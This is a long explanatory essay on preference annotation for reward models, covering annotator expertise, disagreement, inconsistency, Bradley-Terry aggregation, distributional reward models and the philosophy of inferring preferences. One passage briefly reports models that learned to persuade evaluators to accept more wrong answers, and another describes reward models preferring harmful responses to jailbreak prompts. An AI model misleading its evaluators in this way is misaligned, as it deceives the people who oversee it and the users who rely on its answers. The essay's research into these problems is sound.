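In one example, a developer chose a completion that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while five of eight AI judges chose a version that left it implicit. Developers have to read and maintain the code they accept, so their preference for clarity is understandable. A smaller weight on functional fit means only that it predicted developers' choices less well than the judges', not that developers accept broken code.

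Comparing developers with AI judges can't show how developers differ from people who don't program. The chat votes came from Chatbot Arena, which doesn't check whether visitors are developers. The completion votes include only cases where the voter chose the second option shown.

The study's check on human agreement is especially useful for choosing annotators. For 30 pairs each of completions, chat answers and edits, it compared the original user's choice with the majority choice of other annotators. The choices matched on 25 pairs of completions, 21 of chat answers and 20 of edits. With so few pairs, the margin of error for edits is about 17 percentage points. Still, an annotator who can program may not know what someone else's project needs, and hiring better programmers wouldn't supply that information.

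### One expert or several crowdworkers?

Xu and colleagues paid their experts $3.25 per comparison, and each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes. Suppose a crowd label costs $0.65, a fifth as much, and that an expert is right on 85% of pairs and each crowdworker on 70%.

If crowdworkers make independent mistakes and every pair is equally difficult, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. That's almost as accurate as the expert, and two more crowdworkers would raise it to 87%.

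Now suppose that in 20% of pairs, the wrong response contains a fluently written error that most crowdworkers miss. Each crowdworker is right on only 30% of those pairs and 80% of the rest, which still averages 70%. The expert is right 85% of the time on both kinds of pair.

| Crowd labels per pair | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
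| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

With the shared error, 101 crowdworkers do worse than one expert and cost about 20 times as much. Extra votes don't remove the error because it is a systematic bias. Spreading the five labels over five different pairs wouldn't help either, because the same error would affect those pairs too.

The developer could do better at the same cost by assigning five crowdworkers to each easy pair and one expert to each difficult pair. Their judgments would be right 92% of the time. To do this, the developer has to know which pairs are difficult. Crowd disagreement is a poor guide, since two crowdworkers would agree on 58% of the difficult pairs and 68% of the easy ones. Sorting by subject, or using an AI fact-checker as Jain and colleagues did, would probably work better.

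Real crowds may fall between the two columns. In *PO-EMO* (2020), a study of emotions in poetry, adding crowdworkers steadily brought their combined labels closer to the experts'. With ten workers, kappa between the crowd and the experts was only 0.24, compared with 0.70 among the experts. Agreement was still rising at that point, so the study doesn't show where it would have stopped. A developer can test their own crowd by having experts label a few hundred pairs and checking whether the crowd majority keeps getting closer to the experts' labels as the number of workers grows.

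### Matching annotators to the task

Experts are worth paying for when users could mistake a wrong answer for a right one. Intended users are better judges of whether an answer is clear, pleasant or suited to their purpose, because an expert can only guess at that.

| Task | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| Correctness of medical, legal or scientific answers | Specialists in that subject, with time and sources to check |
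| Clarity of an explanation for beginners | Beginners, after experts have checked the facts |
| Code completions and edits | Developers working on the project, plus automated tests |
| Stories for a general audience | Readers from that audience |
| Emotional support | Users for whether it feels helpful, clinicians for whether it reinforces a harmful interpretation |

Many tasks need both kinds of judgment, and asking one person for a single overall preference mixes them. For medical advice to patients, specialists could first reject answers with serious errors or omissions, and patients could then choose among the rest. This would keep patients from choosing a dangerous answer for its warm tone or tidy list, and specialists from choosing an unreadable one for its technical detail. None of these studies tested that arrangement, so a developer should compare it with expert-only and patient-only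 labels on the same answers. The comparison should measure both the errors that get through and how well patients understand the winning answers.

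## Interpreting disagreement and inconsistency

Two annotators may choose different responses because they want different things or because one of them made a mistake. An annotator who sees the same pair twice and chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday may have no firm preference. An auditor can separate disagreement between annotators from each annotator's own inconsistency by showing them some pairs twice.

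The repeats also allow an estimate of how much annotators differ from one another. Suppose each annotator has their own probability, p, of choosing response A over response B. That annotator makes the same choice twice p² + (1 − p)² of the time. Two different annotators agree m² + (1 − m)² of the time, where m is the average of p. Averaging the first expression over annotators and subtracting the second gives

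test-retest consistency − inter-annotator agreement = 2 × variance of p

If annotators repeat 80% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 60%, their probabilities of choosing a given response have a variance of 0.10, so they typically differ from the average by about 32 percentage points. If both figures are 60%, annotators don't differ from one another in any lasting way.

| Annotators repeat their own choice | Annotators agree with each other | Likely explanation |
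|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | Most share a firm preference, which may be a shared bias |
| 95% | 55% | They hold firm but opposing preferences |
| 60% | 58% | Few have a firm preference between these responses |

People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Different annotators' overall ratings correlated only moderately (0.47), but each annotator's own ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pair again much later, in reverse order. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates difficult items from lasting differences between annotators, and its case study attributes most disagreement to the annotators. Similarity ratings aren't preferences, though, and few preference datasets include the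 repeated ratings an auditor would need to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves.

### Disagreement between annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) reports that annotators favoured opposite responses, with at least one of them having more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figures include the annotations that NVIDIA left out of its public release because of high disagreement.

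The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal compared with another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
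| Complying compared with refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) is an example of an underspecified task because it can fairly be read in at least two ways. One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

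The verbosity figures suggest that the slight average preference for longer responses hides disagreement between individuals about how much detail they want.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The causes they assigned to disagreements are only moderately reliable evidence for this. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, length is an obvious explanation, but annotators also agree on many pairs with unequal lengths. Errors are harder to see, so the researchers may have missed some, as annotators do.

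The 39% figure also doesn't show that tastes differ, because annotators with identical preferences can disagree by chance. If four such annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a pair with a score gap of 1, all four choose the same response only 29% of the time. Requiring at least one strong preference removes some of these chance disagreements, but not all.

The newer analysis in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The paper reports that annotators took opposite sides on 46% of MultiPref pairs and that their answers formed separate clusters on 37%. It interprets this as structured disagreement rather than small fluctuations around an average. But four labels per pair are too few to tell two camps from one group of uncertain people. If every annotator had a 40% chance of calling a tie, a 20% chance of slightly preferring each response and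 a 10% chance of strongly preferring each, four annotators would take opposite sides 55% of the time. They would also leave an unused answer between two used ones 39% of the time, which looks like two clusters.

### Inconsistency within one annotator

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68.0% test-retest consistency, the best available figure for actual comparisons. This is compatible with fairly clear preferences because, leaving ties aside, someone who would choose the same response 80% of the time repeats 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²). Consistency was low when people had first called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

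Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets by comparing the ratings each person gave to near-identical items in PRISM and to similar prompts in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

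Both overall rates should be interpreted with caution. The paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If 80% of them differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, yet the identical items the researchers examined closely differed by an average of 35. The published figures may describe different sets of pairs.

The PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. PluriHarms treats three of these pairs as equivalent, but in the other four it considers one prompt to deserve a higher harm rating. In one of those four, for example, one prompt asked for a student's grades and the other asked for personal details more broadly. Roughly two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies come from these four pairs, where some difference in ratings was appropriate. The three equivalent pairs are more informative, and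 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of the same request 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to sort annotators' inconsistent responses into four types. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, and argued that many respondents had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues applied their scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated the same model's response to the same prompt more than once, with identical wording each time.

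| Type | What happens | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference from whatever seems relevant at the time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
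| Genuine but unsettled preference | The annotator cares about the issue but hasn't settled on a view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix tasks that produce artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

This is a useful set of possibilities, but 44 cases are weak evidence about which of them is common. The researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so the shares don't apply to annotation in general. They also classified the cases themselves, and acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and count this in the scheme's favour. But this result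 follows largely from their method, which partly involved asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

PRISM's design may also explain some of the gaps. Participants could see up to four responses at once, so a plain greeting might have scored low beside a warmer one and high beside a broken one. Ratings are also harder to repeat than choices. Someone who rates a response 87 the first time and 54 the second may still prefer it to the alternative both times, which would leave the preference label unchanged.

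Consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will make consistent choices, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. An auditor could ask annotators what they think the criterion means, then clarify the instructions and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

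### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent annotators

The more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators gave lower harm ratings, so removing them raises the average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing them also changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. People who rate almost everything above 85 can't produce a 15-point gap, so they will seem consistent whether or not they read carefully. Some of the correlation between inconsistency and low harm ratings (−0.65) may come from this ceiling. Discarding annotators also leaves fewer votes, which can change the verdict on close prompts. To interpret the 18.6%, an auditor should compare it with the share of verdicts that change after removing the same number of annotators at random.

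Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' consistency, so developers can't easily screen for it when hiring.

### What a single score does with disagreement

If 60% of labels favour response A over response B, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.41, whether every annotator leans slightly towards A or 60% strongly like it and 40% strongly dislike it.

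With more than two responses, the effect on the ranking can be surprising. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare every pair equally often and always choose according to their own ranking.

| Response | Share of wins | Average number of rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 1.4 |
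| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.4 |

Response A wins each of its comparisons, and most people rank it first. But the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores response B 0.31 points above A and predicts that 58% of people will prefer B, when 60% actually prefer A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained with hidden context on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their average share of wins. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

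B may be an acceptable winner, because nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on how often annotators compare each pair of responses. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C, A wins instead. Annotators can also gain by lying. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

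Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and inconveniences the other 80% by one point. Showing it gains an average of 1.2 points per student, but 80% of labels favour not showing it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Bradley-Terry does recover it when hidden context causes the same pattern of variation in the value of every response. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because the information matters a lot to a few students and little to the rest.

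### Majority labels and vote shares

When several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority choice, so a 6–4 vote and a 10–0 vote produce the same label. Developers can instead train on every label, or on the share of votes each response received. This preserves the 60% preference in the 6–4 vote, but the reward model still reduces it to a single difference between the two responses' scores.

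Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using several datasets. They trained small reward models on MultiPref and tested how well they predicted choices in PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236 and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, so overconfidence made the majority-trained model's probabilities less accurate than that constant guess. But the majority-trained model did better on RewardBench, another reward model benchmark, choosing the right response 75.9% of the time compared with 71.7% for the model trained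 on vote shares. Majority labels may still suit tasks with a clear right answer.

Training a Bradley-Terry model on all the labels, rather than only the majority label for each pair, doesn't make it good at recognising contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained models both ways and tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Given one such pair and one other pair, both chosen at random, the score gap identified the contested pair only 44–49% of the time with either kind of training, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A small gap is a poor sign of conflict because it can also mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good.

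Vote shares from a few annotators are noisy. If people are evenly split between two responses, four annotators will divide 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. The rest of the time, their votes will show a majority that doesn't exist in the wider population. Training on many pairs averages out this noise, but a 3–1 vote on a single pair is weak evidence of what most people prefer.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

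Another approach is to predict a range of scores for each response, wide where people are likely to disagree and narrow where they aren't. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Their reward models' input didn't include which instructions the annotator had followed, so the instructions were hidden context.

The researchers tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. One of the distributional models preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when each response was scored by the average of its predicted range. Scoring by the bottom end of the range instead reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy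 on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. This rule penalises responses that some annotators would reward and others would strongly reject, because their predicted ranges are wide.

Zhang and colleagues improved on the method in 2025 by also using ties and strength of preference. Their model predicts an average and a spread for each response, then converts the difference between two responses into probabilities of a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. It identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref. A version that predicts the whole range of ratings reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Both clearly improve on the Bradley-Terry models but are still far from reliable. The first model predicted individual annotators' choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model.

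Fang and colleagues point out that a model that learns both an average and a spread for each response can't determine the size of either from comparisons alone, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted vote shares unchanged. They address this by asking people whether each response, judged by itself, clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1 on the score scale and scores follow a normal distribution. If 84% of people say a response clears the low bar and 50% say it clears the high one, its average and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% say it clears the low bar and 50% still say it clears the high one, its average is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2, which means people disagree about it twice as much.

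In the experiments, however, AI models supplied the judgments about the bars. Using one model's judgments raised accuracy after training on MultiPref from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench but lowered it from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE-P. Some of the gain may come from learning the stronger model's opinions rather than a better account of human disagreement. Fang and colleagues also used a reward model, not people, to judge the policies trained with their method.

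A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two groups of raters who disagree. The diffusion reward model from Wang and colleagues can, because it generates many possible scores for each response, and these can form any pattern. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, its predictions were closer to the real spread of ratings than a baseline that predicts the same spread for every response (an average distance of 0.80 rating points, compared with 1.03). On correctness ratings, it did better than the baseline on one measure of distance and slightly worse on two others. It predicted separate groups of scores for 63% of responses that had received both high and low helpfulness ratings. But it also did so for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so it often predicts disagreement where raters nearly agreed.

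*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward models instead of one. For any pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that score one response higher should match the share of people who prefer it. In the three-response example, a model that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 60% and another that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 40% would reproduce every vote share exactly. The researchers train the first model on the vote shares, train each later model on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after every step.

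On four datasets, two to four models together usually matched the vote shares better than any single model that always predicts the majority choice could. This is a weak comparison, because such a model in effect predicts 100% when the true share is 60%. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict 60%, but it can't separate two coherent sets of preferences, each of which could train its own policy. One of the four datasets also contains scores from AI models rather than people.

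These sets of preferences don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and C in the second, but as Halpern and colleagues point out, you can't tell from anonymous pairwise votes which population produced them. To tell them apart, a developer needs to record which labels came from the same annotator, and preferably have annotators rank several responses at once.

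### Differences between groups

An auditor with annotator records can check whether disagreement follows group lines such as age, country or religion, much as MultiPref lets an auditor compare experts with crowdworkers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people to examine how annotators' demographics affect the trained model. It varied who supplied the ratings, along with technical choices such as the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement, and found that together they determine how the model behaves. An auditor who compares models trained on different groups' labels should therefore keep those technical choices the same.

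A difference between groups can matter for training even when group membership is a poor predictor of an individual's preference. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another prefer response A. Two people from different groups agree 50% of the time, while two people from the same group agree 52% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. Knowing people's groups therefore hardly helps to predict whether they will agree. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, which is one reason they avoid predefined groups.

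Even a large difference between groups can be hard to see in the overall total if one group is small. If 10% of annotators come from a group that prefers B nine times out of ten, and everyone else prefers A 70% of the time, A gets 64% of the labels, which looks like ordinary mild disagreement. An auditor can find the difference by calculating how often each group prefers A. But testing dozens of groups will turn up some differences by chance, so any surprising result needs checking on new response pairs.

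### Does majority voting hide valid answers?

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement in Malaysia, where opinion can divide sharply by ethnicity and region. It cites a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49% to 48% between keeping privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% favoured the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Some factual questions also have more than one defensible answer. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

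In the experiment, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a favourite. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the most popular response would discard the other acceptable ones. The responses in one of the three positions were the most popular on 14 prompts, although they had majority support on 73.

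This shows that a choice between responses can hide how acceptable the rejected one is. It is weaker evidence about minority views, because the discarded responses it counts had majority support. The 79% is also about what we'd expect from generous judges. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, at least two responses would have won majority support on about 81% of prompts. The written justifications that Chua and colleagues quote are better evidence that the discarded responses were valid, because they give coherent local or practical reasons for accepting them.

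Zhang and colleagues' underspecified prompts are a clearer case of valid readings that a majority label would erase. If one reading of the PostgreSQL prompt gets more votes, the reward model learns that the other was worse. AI judges have the same effect in benchmarks. On MultiPref, one judge declared a winner in 74% of pairs with diverging preferences and 73% of pairs where annotators agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Six were ambiguous prompts where one model had asked the user to clarify, and the response asking for clarification lost in five of them.

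Some minority votes are slips rather than valid readings. Showing the pair again to the annotators in the minority would help tell the two apart, because few of them will repeat a slip.

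## Deciding which influences the reward model should reproduce

An auditor can find out that longer answers win more often, and even that the extra words caused annotators to choose them. But whether the reward model should favour longer answers depends on what people want from an answer, and the same choices can fit very different accounts of what they want.

### Why choices alone can't settle it

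Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response B gives three steps. Response A gives the same steps, explains why each one works and adds advice for silk. Annotators choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. At least four explanations could account for this preference.

| Possible explanation | How much better A is for readers | Effect of bias | Share choosing A |
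|---|---|---|---|
| Readers want the extra detail | +1 | None | 73% |
| Readers don't care, but length looks like quality | 0 | Adds 1 point to A | 73% |
| Readers want brevity, but length looks like quality | −1 | Adds 2 points to A | 73% |
| Readers want brevity, and annotators pick the response they like less | −1 | Reverses the gap | 73% |

The reward model should favour A if readers want the detail, score the two equally if they don't care, and favour B if they want brevity. More labels won't help determine which is true, because every explanation predicts the same labels.

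In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. This holds even for an observer who can predict the person's choice in every situation, so experiments don't solve the problem. For example, if an auditor pads a response with repetition and it wins more often, someone could still argue that people enjoy repetition.

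Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pairing of wants and biases. Changing "people pursue what they want" to "people pursue the opposite of what they want" adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Some absurd pairings are among the simplest, such as one in which a person wants exactly whatever they happen to do. They argue informally that a realistic account is probably longer, since it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The formal results assume a reasonable programming language.

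An ordinary reward model comes close to equating what people choose with what they want. It treats random variation in their choices as error and everything systematic as preference. Training on uncorrected labels therefore assumes that annotators have no systematic biases, so it isn't neutral.

### Assumptions people already share

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

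Some plausible assumptions about preference labels are that annotators try to pick the better response, that nobody cares which side of the screen it was on, and that people who want a true answer don't want a false one they mistook for true. The first assumption rules out the last row of the table. If we also assume that nobody values repetition for its own sake, the padding experiment becomes informative. If repetition alone adds half a point, the other half of A's lead probably comes from its content.

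Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a broader assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An annotator with two minutes to compare two long answers might sensibly use length as a cue, but would have no reason to pick the worse answer on purpose. The same assumption justifies giving more weight to choices people made after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply, partly because they seemed to require treating human goals as if they were evolution's. This objection is weaker for labels, because the limits that matter include deadlines and rates of pay, which an auditor can look up.

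Evidence about how someone made a choice also helps show what they wanted. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. She would call in either case, so it would help to know whether she was judging the cards or Bob's manner. Similarly, it helps to know whether an annotator opened a citation before rewarding it.

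### Reproducing people's actual choices

The simplest policy is to train on the labels as they are. The best argument for it is that a developer who corrects a label may be replacing the annotator's taste with their own. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defends a similar principle in economics, that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal some hidden objective.

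A reward model can't reproduce choices that contradict each other. If annotators pick whichever response comes first, their preference between the same two responses changes with the order. The model can't account for this because its input is only the prompt and one response, so it will attribute the position effect to whatever features the first responses happened to have. There is also less reason to defer to people's choices when they are choosing for others. Someone who picks a long answer for themselves has to read it, while an annotator's label affects the answers that strangers get.

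A system can also cause the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that people like the product. They would call this overriding people's preferences, meaning putting people in situations where their behaviour serves those preferences badly. The models that Wen and colleagues trained may have done something similar when they persuaded evaluators to accept more wrong answers. If we treated every approval as a true preference, we would count this as an improvement.

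### Choices made with better information

Bernheim and Rangel still use people's choices as the guide, but trust some choices more than others. They first separate the options from the circumstances of choosing by imagining that someone else decides for the person. If a planner has to give you a red car or a green one, your own choice is a useful guide, because the colour means the same to you whoever chooses. The time when you chose and an irrelevant number you had just seen are circumstances of your choosing.

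This criterion suits reward models, which also select answers for people who never see the alternatives. Users see an answer's length and tone no matter who picked it, but they don't see its position in the pair or how tired the annotator was.

Bernheim and Rangel then count one option as better only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Annotators are too inconsistent to meet that standard, so an auditor would have to relax it and require only that a response win most comparisons in every condition. In the earlier position examples, response A counts as better if it wins 70% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second. If it wins 92% and 23% of the time, neither response counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel leave such cases unranked rather than guess.

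Independent evidence that someone misunderstood the options can narrow the gaps. A person might choose one thing after hearing the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, the choice based on hearing is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person made it in suspect conditions like these and it contradicts their choices in sound conditions. The mistake is in the person's understanding of the options, not their taste. An annotator has made a mistake if they prefer an answer for its impressive statistic and change their mind on learning that the model invented it, but not if they simply like a cheerful answer.

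Trusting whichever choice people make most often may not work, because the best conditions for judging may be rare. Most annotators work quickly, so hurried labels would outnumber careful ones. Asking annotators which of their conflicting labels to trust doesn't work either, because someone would then have to decide whether to trust their answer.

A more ambitious standard is what annotators would choose if they were fully informed and had unlimited time. But a beginner who knew everything about wine stains wouldn't need an explanation, so fully informed choices would undervalue what real beginners need. It makes more sense to correct annotators' beliefs about the responses, such as whether a quotation is real, and leave the reader's own knowledge as it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that informed preferences are a useful target when people change their minds because they learned something.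 They are less useful when people come to value different things, for instance by adopting a new way of life, because neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed.

### When there may be no preference underneath

Careful questioning can recover a preference only if the person already has one. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Slovic showed in 1995 that people construct preferences as they answer, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. Someone may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher numerical rating, and neither answer is necessarily a distortion of the other.

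Constructed preferences can still be worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. They make an exception when the choice changes with surface wording or presentation order. Firmer preferences tend to last, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what people do, and fit their related attitudes. But if questions help create preferences, the developer is partly responsible for those preferences and should choose a way of asking that they can defend.

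In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the idea that removing people's errors reveals what they truly prefer. They think it presupposes a perfectly rational agent inside each person. In one experiment they discuss, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when selling one they had just received, but $3.12 when choosing between a mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but that doesn't tell us which value is correct.

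They also imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. Suppose he gained Einstein's intelligence, complete information and perfect self-control. If the reasons for cake and for fruit still didn't determine which he should choose, he could take whichever was more prominent without breaking any rule of reasoning, so removing his errors wouldn't necessarily reveal a preference for either one.

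Developers can accept this argument and still correct for position. If annotators have no favourite between two answers, balancing the order gives each answer half the labels, and the reward model rightly learns a tie. The argument matters more for length and tone. An annotator might like a detailed answer in one setting and a brief one in another, and if a developer calls one of these the true preference, that is the developer's own decision. Infante and colleagues don't object to making inconsistent choices consistent so that a model can use them, as long as nobody claims to have found what people really want. They call this regularisation, and any reward model that gives each response a single score needs some of it.

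They also concede that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the cheaper one is better however the customer perceives them. Responses can be ranked in a similar way on factual accuracy and on whether their code works. Tone and level of detail are more like the choice between cake and fruit, where the ranking depends on how the person perceives the options.

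*The econ within or the econ above* replies that we can make sense of purified preferences without an inner agent by relying on structural rationality, which in philosophy usually means coherence among a person's attitudes rather than a good process of reasoning. This may well answer the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine whether the mug is worth $7.12 or $3.12, only that its owner shouldn't hold both values at once.

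### The charge of paternalism

A developer who overrides people's choices for their own good can be accused of paternalism. Infante and colleagues point out that calling those choices mistakes makes the paternalism easier to accept. A parent may be right to limit a two-year-old's chocolate, but the child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake. Likewise, a developer who removes friendly language because users "wouldn't really want it" may be imposing their own taste.

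The charge of paternalism is weak when the developer is helping people get what they were already trying to get. An annotator who fell for an invented citation wanted a reliable answer, so discarding that label serves the annotator's own aim. Protecting someone other than the user isn't paternalism. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler also argue that some paternalism is unavoidable, using the example of a cafeteria director who has to put some dish at the front. A reward model likewise has to favour some answers over others. Still, developers could avoid much of the problem by letting users set length and tone.

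### Reasonable disagreement and the assistant's role

Some questions have several good answers, such as 1957 and 1963 for Malaysia's independence, and a developer may want to keep them all. Chua and colleagues argue that a score based on popularity can't show whether a losing response is valid, though they don't claim that every losing response is.

The best argument for preserving such disagreement is that choosing a winner would invent a collective preference that people don't have. But someone still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. Many people can accept a false answer about vaccines, so acceptance isn't enough to make a disagreement reasonable.

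Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to the role of an assistant for a standard. They observe that developers usually ask annotators which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would personally enjoy. Annotators therefore judge how good a response is of its kind, much as a person can recognise a good violin without wanting one. On this view, labels are evidence about the standard the model should meet.

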